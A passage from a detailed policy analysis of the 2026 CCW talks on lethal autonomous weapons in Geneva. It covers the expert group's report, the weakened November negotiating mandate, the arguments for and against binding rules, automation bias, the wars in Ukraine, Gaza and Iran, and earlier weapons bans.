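Turkey's statement does not decide what the text means for other states, but the report was not legally binding, and the other parties needed Turkey's agreement to adopt it. The statement shows how a state could accept a requirement of human judgment without expecting to change what its forces do. Turkey added that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

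### An advance or a minimum

In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result" when he presented it to the committee preparing the review conference, according to the United Nations transcript. He acknowledged that no delegation had got what it wanted and that each felt it had made difficult concessions. Britain warmly welcomed the report as a significant milestone, and China and Russia also welcomed the consensus. But Russia still saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and thought each state should decide what form human control takes.

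Austria told the same meeting that the report was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of drafting. *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, quotes Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, as saying that states had "substantially diluted" their work in the last hours. It also reports that the United States had sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgment.

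Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the report with different things. The report was a clear advance on 2023 because the group now had a common description of the weapons, a reference to human judgment and an account of how people should exercise it. It was weaker than the June draft because some of the most practical provisions had been removed. The ICRC judged the text by what it would take to protect people in war, and by that standard even the June draft had serious gaps.

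Governments that wanted a stronger text had set limits on what they would accept. On the Thursday, Switzerland called the revised draft the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned that further deletions would endanger the whole package. Brazil considered any further dilution untenable. Both then joined the consensus on a weaker text. Their warnings had little force because rejecting a thin report would probably have meant no report at all, leaving the review conference with nothing to build on.

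The campaigners faced the same problem. During the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, arguing that anything less would undo twelve years of progress. After the adoption it listed what had been lost, but said the text "provides a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". These positions can be consistent, because negotiators can restore what experts have deleted. But praise for the report is weak evidence of its quality, because supporters of a treaty needed a text good enough to negotiate from, and their opponents were glad to have proof that the existing forum worked without a treaty.

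Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that now favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch had planned in March to leave recommendations about the future out of the report. The group eventually made two, asking the review conference to consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

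## The review conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, so the parties to the CCW had to decide at its Seventh Review Conference whether the experts should continue and whether they should now write a treaty. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, worked out the new mandate with Elmer Schialer, the ambassador of Peru.

### The competing plans

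Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed a year of treaty negotiations before Schialer published his draft mandate on 23 October. The United States responded on 4 November with a plan for a non-binding document. The table compares these plans with the mandate the parties adopted. It draws on 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents.

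| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 review conference | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal force | Annual meeting of 2028 | 10 a year |

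Schialer's plan allowed thirty days of negotiations, five more than the seven countries' plan, but spread them over two years, which probably made it easier for hesitant governments to accept. The seven countries argued that the parties should take their remaining disagreements into negotiations without another round of discussion first.

The American paper argued against a treaty on practical grounds, saying that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. On this timetable, the parties would have received the result fifteen years after they created the GGE. Løvold reported that Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, had told states to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

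### What the counts of supporters measured

Campaigners published several counts of the states in favour, and it is easy to read them as one rising series. They measured different things.

The lowest counts of supporting states include only signatories. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the GGE chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. When they submitted the statement as a working paper that November, 44 states backed it, and 47 backed an updated version in September 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, adds states that took the same position in their own speeches or through a group. That brought the total to 46 at the end of 2025 and 76 by 4 September 2026. Most of the increase came in one week in March, when a group of African states joined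 the call, according to WILPF, the peace organisation behind Reaching Critical Will.

Those 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, had agreed to negotiate an "instrument", but some had never explicitly supported a binding one. The versions of the text they had endorsed predated the cuts of early September.

The figure of 98 comes from the middle of the conference and counts states by their position on a legally binding instrument. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* calls them all supporters, but Jurist reports that the campaign recorded 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government that is open to a treaty has promised very little, so the difference between 76 and 98 does not show that 22 governments changed their minds in ten weeks. The 2021 review conference is a better comparison, because the same campaign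 then counted 68 states in favour of a legal instrument. Support had grown a good deal in five years, even if some of the 98 were only willing to talk.

Most journalists put the number of states at about 100. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Genève* (2026) used that figure, and a swissinfo report excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) said "nearly 100". These numbers may well come from the campaign's count, in which case they don't confirm it independently.

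The majority was also less dominant in the discussions than in overall numbers. Russia spoke most often at the GGE's March session. Of the 26 most frequent speakers, Automated Decision Research found that 13 states supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

### A week of shrinking text

Diplomats had expected trouble from the first morning. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported the day before the conference opened that Russia would probably object to the long-standing practice of letting observers, including the European Union, speak. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda over this, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used much the same tactic at the 2024 annual meeting.

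The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, or agreed on the opening part of their final declaration. They also could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. The final document records these failures without naming who objected, according to 日本時事新聞.

The parties negotiated the mandate behind closed doors. The only detailed account of the successive drafts is by Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an organisation that advocates stronger rules. Other sources confirm how the week began and ended, but not the drafts in between.

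A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. One proposed change would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate, and so returned the experts to the kind of work they had just finished. Another would have replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments", removing the commitment to a treaty.

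Under another sentence drafted by Thursday, the new rules would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with additions only "where necessary". Even a binding protocol might then have added little. If a commander may lawfully send a munition to search a town for six hours today, a treaty that only codifies the law would still allow it. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but does not say which of them proposed each alternative.

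On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". This would set out existing law, describe measures to help armies follow it, and develop further rules "where appropriate". Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework. The term may have appealed because it kept the word "protocol" while suggesting that the document could contain little.

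The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) appeared the same afternoon. Treaty supporters spent the next several hours weakening the description of what states would negotiate.

The first revision shortened "framework protocol" to "protocol", which made the text clearer but no more acceptable to its opponents. The next version was "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". This would no longer have guaranteed a treaty, but any state that wanted something else would have had to argue for it. Mixing binding and voluntary provisions had a precedent in the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war, which has a voluntary annex of good practices.

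The presumption in favour of a treaty was removed next, leaving "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", which still promised supporters some binding content. At around two on Saturday morning that promise was removed too, and the text on the screen became "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording would have postponed the whole question of legal force, but it would have committed the parties to negotiating an instrument that limited weapons in some way.

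Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", though the CCW's full title begins with almost the same words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report.

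Thöni confirmed the most important change. He told AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had opposed the word "negotiate" and eventually accepted "elaborate", as Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) reported. The Guardian attributed the collapse of the talks to Russian objections, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. These reports are good evidence that Russia was behind the change of verb.

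Responsibility for losing the protocol is more widely shared. Blick named the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement, and RTL Lëtzebuerg added Israel. The American position was public before the conference opened. The United States wanted a non-binding document, so it had no reason to accept the word "protocol" or even a presumption of one.

In hindsight, supporters seem to have made their concessions in a poor order. If Russia could not accept negotiations of any kind, dropping the protocol was never going to win it over, and by the time supporters dropped the verb "negotiate" they had little left to trade. Dropping the verb first might not have worked better, though, because the United States would still have opposed a protocol.

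### The mandate to 2028

Under the final document, which the parties adopted with oral amendments, the GGE is to draw up an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", a phrase taken from the 2023 mandate. The instrument should specify how the principles and requirements of the law of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can carry them out. The experts are also to consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. Thursday's draft had gone further, providing for new rules where necessary.

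The GGE will meet for ten days a year, which should cost about $348,700 annually. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The chair will report on progress to the parties' annual meeting that November, and the group's report is due at the 2028 annual meeting. The parties also agreed to hire one more full-time employee for the convention's small support staff.

The parties formally endorsed the elements that the GGE had adopted in September, which gives the experts an agreed but modest text to start from. In a working paper for the conference, the ICRC pointed out that the experts had not agreed on specific prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. It wrote that a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but had not made it into the final text. The ICRC argued that negotiators should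 include this ban in a protocol, together with a ban on weapons that target people.

In their 2028 report, the experts must recommend what form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties then decide. A government opposed to a treaty can therefore block the instrument's wording, the recommendation on its form, or its adoption as a protocol.

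Thöni described the task more ambitiously than the mandate does. He told AFP that the talks would have to establish which weapons the law of war may prohibit and which ones states may only regulate. The experts can still pursue this two-tier approach even though the words "prohibitions and restrictions" have been removed, but Russia can object when they do.

A government that agrees to negotiate accepts that the aim is an agreement, and others can hold it to that. Russia has accepted only that the experts should elaborate a document. In practice, this may look much like negotiating a treaty, since diplomats argue over the document line by line under a rule that lets any of them object.

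### A step forward or a failure

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward in humanitarian disarmament and evidence that progress was possible despite geopolitical tensions, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). The ministry acknowledged that the main work, finishing the instrument, was still to come. Switzerland had chaired the conference and so had an interest in presenting it as a success.

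The wording of successive mandates gives its case some support. The parties asked the experts for "possible measures" in 2021, "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and the instrument in 2026. They also told the experts, for the first time, to recommend whether the result should be binding. The United States had to give way as well. It got the ten days a year it wanted, but not the non-binding document or the report in 2031 that it had asked for.

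Critics compared the outcome with what most states had asked for. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. Blick quoted a statement from Stop Killer Robots that called the mandate watered down and said it did not really open the way to a binding instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

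The critics have the stronger case, though "empty" goes too far. The experts had an order to "elaborate" once before, and in 2022 they reported only that they had "discussed the elaboration" of measures. The request for an instrument makes a similar report harder to justify, but nothing in the procedure prevents one. The experts also needed thirty days of formal meetings to agree on the elements, and now have only twenty to turn them into a complete document and settle a dispute over legal force that has lasted since the talks began.

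There is little sign that the decisive governments will change their minds by then. The 2028 annual meeting will probably be held in November, as usual, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The American delegation is therefore likely to answer to the same administration that proposed a non-binding document in 2026.

Treaty supporters could have refused the mandate, as Stop Killer Robots had urged if it did not specify a protocol. They accepted it, as Austria and its allies had accepted a weak mandate in 2021. Without a mandate, the GGE's work would have ended that year.

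## The arguments against binding rules and the replies to them

Governments that resist a treaty rarely defend weapons that nobody controls. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told the other CCW parties in September 2026 that human control was an important part of complying with the law of war. Russia objects that binding rules would add nothing useful and might do harm, and other governments make versions of the same argument.

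### Existing law is enough

Russia, the United States and Israel have argued for years that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. That law governs attacks rather than technologies, so an attack that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is unlawful whether a gunner or a program aimed it. Armies adopted guided missiles and armed drones without new treaties. A new rule can also weaken an old one, because lawyers may argue that whatever the new rule leaves out is permitted. Russia also considers existing law sufficient for explosive weapons in populated areas, and rejected new norms on them at the same September meeting for that reason.

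Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the United States accepts human judgment and control as useful guidance for obeying the law but denies that the law requires them. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that the law implicitly requires them. India and Israel worried instead that the wording might leave it unclear whether control was needed throughout design and deployment as well as use.

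This disagreement is the best reply to the objection. The law binds commanders and states, but it doesn't specify how much control a commander needs over a weapon to comply, and governments that accept the law interpret it differently. If a colonel sends a munition over a town for six hours, American lawyers may consider the act lawful while Austrian lawyers consider it unlawful. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulas on AI targeting. Officers in one joint headquarters may therefore apply different standards to the same strike.

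Even the American delegation came close to conceding at the September meeting that existing law is not fully clear. It said the group needed more time on how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and on when an army must review one that it has modified.

The objection is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are unregulated, but it does not show that the existing rules are specific enough. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the missing detail should be binding. In September, Brazil complained that the report failed to recognise a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which Brazil believes already follows from existing law. The United States had called that prohibition duplicative, but a government that won't write down what it regards as settled law leaves others unsure how it interprets that law.

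### Autonomy might spare civilians

American diplomats made the humanitarian case in a March 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which named five ways autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. Munitions could destroy or disarm themselves if they missed their targets. Software could make commanders more aware of civilians nearby and improve estimates of what a strike would do. Machines could identify, track, select and engage targets more accurately. Soldiers who send a robot ahead would be under less pressure to shoot back at once, because their own lives would not be at risk.

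People under that pressure do make terrible mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team both reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos had about as much control over that attack as any treaty would require.

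Ramos still opposes letting a machine make the decision. Software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but a person would still have decided. Ramos thinks autonomous attack may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little a sensor could mistake for a target. But a child crouching by a street may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which.

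Most of the benefits on the American list do not depend on a machine choosing its target. An army can have self-destructing munitions, better information about civilians and better estimates of blast damage while an officer approves every strike. A remotely piloted robot would reduce the pressure to shoot back as much as an autonomous one. Only the claim that machines can select and engage targets more accurately is an argument for autonomous attack.

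That claim needs evidence from use in conditions like those the weapon will face. Russia said in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war, but it gave no figures. Outsiders can rarely check such claims. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon would not discuss its review of any particular autonomous weapon.

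Tests may also overstate how well a weapon will perform in combat, where an enemy will try to fool it. In a letter to the US defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing American troops or civilians in a country that hosts them. The host might then close its bases to the United States.

The claim that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths depends on users being able to predict what the weapons will do. Yet Russia refused to accept the September text's requirements of predictability and reliability unless those terms were defined. The humanitarian argument supports allowing some autonomous weapons, as the two-tier proposals would. It is a poor reason to reject rules on testing or predictability, because such rules would help reduce civilian deaths.

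The argument does conflict with the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. If machines ever recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, such a ban could lead to more deaths. The ICRC doubts that they would. It also warns that even if some armies used these weapons carefully, police forces could adopt them, and armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them.

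### Judgment before launch

Another objection is that "control" is the wrong standard. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that talk of a human "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which armies lack even with conventional weapons. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after the last human decision, and few people would call it uncontrolled. On this view, the judgment of the person who authorises force before the launch is what matters.

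American policy follows the same idea. Its main document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting targets, not by how advanced the software is. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and goes through the ordinary approvals. A weapon that selects targets itself must normally pass a two-stage senior review, with approval from three officials at each stage. A substantial change to its algorithms, its targets or where it will operate can require a new review.

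The senior review is not required for operator-supervised guns like Phalanx when they defend a crewed ship or base against incoming objects, or for supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles from such attacks. The directive does not cover mines. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process but imposed no major new limits, and War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

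It does contain duties that governments could not agree on in Geneva. Developers must use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and the department's ethical principles require its AI to be traceable and reliable. The Pentagon had thus been using terms very similar to those the GGE cut from its text in September 2026 for years before the cut.

The case for relying on judgment made beforehand is much weaker for a six-hour search over a town than for a short flight. The directive limits a weapon to the time and area the commander intended, but sets no maximum for either. Prior judgment could serve as an international standard if it came with those maximums, but without them a commander can meet the standard by intending a longer mission.

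The directive is also subject to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon ninety days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the American think tank CSIS. Gallego's letter quotes the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, stresses that the Pentagon also had to preserve the chain of command. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the old standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

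The ninety days ran out on 3 September, in the final week of the GGE's talks. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for military drone operations. Other governments can learn from the directive but cannot rely on a policy that one administration may rewrite in three months.

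### Whether a human check works

People who want a human to approve each attack assume that the human will catch some of the machine's mistakes. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events shown on their instruments. Students with an aid that was usually right but failed to mention these events responded correctly to only 59 per cent.

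In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introduction to a new system might therefore make operators trust it more without making them better at spotting errors. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a trained crew.

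Trained crews have made the same kind of mistake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado for a missile aimed at its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit picked up a false track of an incoming missile. Its commander ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired without a further order and killed a US Navy pilot, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018).

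John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, blamed much of this on training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he described a culture in which crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. He also thought people were badly suited to watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in during the few seconds when it went wrong.

People can also make mistakes when the machine's data are correct. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan did not involve an autonomous weapon either.

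Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard when the person has little time and sees only what the machine displays. The Tornado attack would have satisfied a rule that merely required someone to approve it. This evidence counts against relying on either the simplest version of human control or a vague duty of judgment. Both need the conditions that Article 36 and UNIDIR described in the first years of the debate, above all time to think and information about the target from a source other than the weapon's own screen.

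### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Reports from recent wars often confuse autonomous weapons with target-recommendation software, which proposes people or objects to attack while a person orders the strike with a separate weapon. The Geneva talks are about autonomous weapons, but most of the best-documented cases involve recommendation software or weapons that follow a target a person has chosen.

In Ukraine, the demand for autonomy comes largely from radio jamming. A drone pilot needs a radio link to send commands and receive video, and a jammer drowns it out with noise on the same frequencies. The link is most fragile near the target, where the drone flies low, hills and buildings weaken the pilot's signal, and enemy jammers are often closest. Once software has locked onto a vehicle, it can guide the drone the rest of the way without the link.

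Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army that sees such results will not readily accept a rule that depends on a working radio link. American planners have the same concern about the Pacific, where, according to War on the Rocks, they expect to fight without reliable communications.

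Drones can withstand jamming without selecting their own targets. Both armies in Ukraine also use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot steer until impact and is immune to radio jamming. The cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range. Software can also guide a drone through the last stretch of its flight by following only a vehicle the pilot has marked. Letting the drone choose a new vehicle serves a different military purpose, which is to avoid wasting a drone that would otherwise miss, but it means attacking something no person has examined.

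Bondar found partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine in early 2025, but none that carried out the whole process alone. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, likewise refers to "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. By September 2026, Ireland was telling the CCW parties that armies were increasingly using autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Armies have probably used fully autonomous weapons in some cases, though outsiders can rarely confirm it.

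The fullest account of target recommendation is *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The officers said that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians at one stage, and that the army knew it was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

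The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to check each target independently. Even if the officers' account is accurate, people ordered the strikes, so the attacks were not autonomous. A protocol limited to autonomous weapons would probably not affect the practice. Yet approving a target in 20 seconds, after checking little more than the person's sex, is close to the reflexive button-pressing that Roff and Moyes, like the American delegation, had dismissed as worthless.

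The reports from the 2026 war with Iran also concern planning. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and Axios that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, within Maven, Palantir's military decision-making platform. Claude's tasks included assessing intelligence, planning strikes and simulating battlefield situations. These tasks come before an attack and don't require a weapon that chooses its own target.

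On 27 February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI then agreed to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI's national security chief argued that its models could not go directly into weapons because they would run only in the cloud. A jammed drone cannot connect to a data centre, so it needs software on board. But a model in the cloud can still rank targets for people and drones to attack, so the cloud restriction is less reassuring than it sounds.

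### The technology is still changing

India's objection is about timing. It told the CCW parties in September 2026 that autonomous weapons technology was evolving rapidly and that rules should be able to keep pace with it. It wanted the GGE to have enough time to keep deliberating, and suggested that states use the group to compare how they carry out the agreed principles at home. It also warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding their peaceful use.

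American experience lends this some support. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's definitions need updating as it brings more AI into its weapons. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole chain of software between finding a target and striking it, which may run on several machines. If the Pentagon thinks its own directive needs a review every year, a treaty that 128 governments have to amend by consensus could soon be out of date.

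However, a treaty need not describe the technology in much detail. It could, for example, bar autonomous searches of more than an hour over a populated area. Negotiators would have to debate the time limit and what counts as populated, but the rule would apply equally to Harpy and to a munition whose software nobody has written yet. The description the GGE agreed on in September is likewise based on what a weapon can do, whatever software it runs. India accepted that description and called the agreed elements a strong foundation.

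Bruun and colleagues trace some of the disputes over definitions to states' interests in how many autonomous weapons a future instrument would cover. These disputes have little to do with technical uncertainty. They report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted to define an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets. These three states worried that a definition without identification would cover ordinary guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that an extra condition might exclude too many weapons.

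India's argument is a good reason to write general duties and revisit them at review conferences. It is a weaker reason to keep deliberating, because there is no sign that the technology will stabilize. In den Bosch drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If states waited, he told Le Poidevin in March 2026, "We will be overtaken by technological developments".

### A treaty without the main military powers

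Singapore shares the hope for binding rules but told the September meeting that a legally binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if states with significant capabilities stayed out. It said a premature instrument would not be the "gold standard" that many governments wanted. South Korea also stressed the need to bring in all the major states.

Probably the most serious objection is that a treaty would not bind the states that refuse to join it. The campaigner Nicole van Rooijen said in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, but they include Israel, Russia and the United States. Rivalry and the difficulty of verification may keep such states out for a long time. A treaty without them would not have applied to Israel's operations in Gaza or American operations in Iran, even if it had covered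 the software they used.

The Philippines told the same meeting that autonomous weapons concern every state, not mainly the great military powers. That justifies giving every state a voice in the talks, but it does not show that a treaty would be effective. The ICRC's warning about proliferation is a better answer. A treaty could stop its members from buying or selling weapons that target people, which would make those weapons harder for police forces and armed groups to get. It could also give officers in joint operations a reason to refuse a partner's weapon. These effects would be worthwhile even if Russia and the United States never joined.

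The objection is somewhat circular when a government that opposes a treaty uses it, because its own refusal to join becomes the evidence that nobody should negotiate. Singapore did not go that far, and suggested more detailed work on legal, operational and technical issues to resolve the differences. But such work won't resolve them if the capable states simply don't want binding rules. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin that without agreement in the CCW, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere. Singapore's warning would then be a fair estimate of what such a treaty could achieve at first, but not a reason to do without one.

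### China's acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China is a major military power that supports a ban in principle, so its position might seem to answer Singapore's concern. The details make it less promising. In a working paper of July 2022, China listed five basic characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout the task.
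- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under China's ban, the ban would cover almost no weapons. A crew can turn Phalanx off. Harpy searches for radar signals, so it does not attack regardless of target. The colonel's munition searches for a particular kind of vehicle and need not learn anything during its six hours over the town. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would be indiscriminate, and the law of war already forbids using such weapons. China's ban would therefore add very little protection.

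China's description of "acceptable" weapons is more demanding. These weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The anti-tank munitions that delegates discussed in 2018 would fail this test, since nobody can recall them after the shell releases them. A drone that continues its attack after jamming cuts its link would also fail, unless its pilot can stop it another way. Such weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable on China's terms, and treaty negotiators would have to decide what to do with them.

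China's conduct suggests that it wants to remain free to develop autonomous weapons. Hiebert cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese armed forces since 2022. They found that the military was prototyping AI that could identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. China also joined Israel, Russia and the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the 2026 summit on responsible military AI in Spain.

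A binding requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time would be stricter than anything the United States has proposed, and stricter than the text the GGE agreed in September. When China spoke to the CCW parties that month, it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate and the continued development of rules within the convention, and did not repeat the requirement.

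## Why other weapons treaties passed and this one has not

States have given up weapons before, sometimes against the wishes of their own armies. Participants in the debate on autonomous weapons often cite three agreements: the CCW protocol on blinding lasers (1995), the landmine treaty (1997) and the cluster munitions treaty (2008). States adopted the laser protocol by consensus, and the main military powers joined it. States negotiated the other two outside the CCW after its parties failed to agree on a ban, and China, India, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

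| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | Moderate, and disputed | High against spread-out targets | High and rising |
| Basis of the definition | The injury the designer intends | What sets the mine off | Number, weight and features of the bomblets | What the system is able to do |
| Visible to outsiders | Partly | Yes | Yes | Often not |
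| Forum | CCW | Talks led by Canada | Talks led by Norway | CCW |
| Main military powers | Joined | Stayed out | Stayed out | Russia and the United States oppose a treaty, China supports a narrow one |

### A ban that cost armies little

The United States had invested heavily in blinding lasers before they were banned. By 1995 it had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by some estimates, according to Human Rights Watch, and had at least five in prototype. It sent two, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but did not use them, and it had not fully fielded any. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reported that the Clinton administration then dropped a 22-year-old policy of allowing blinding lasers and joined 43 other countries in approving a ban. The CCW parties adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, at their first review conference (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New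 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) took effect in July 1998, and a treaty record lists 109 parties.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the ICRC then held four expert meetings on the medical, psychological and legal effects of blinding soldiers. There was little public campaigning, but by 1995 most governments considered blinding soldiers cruel.

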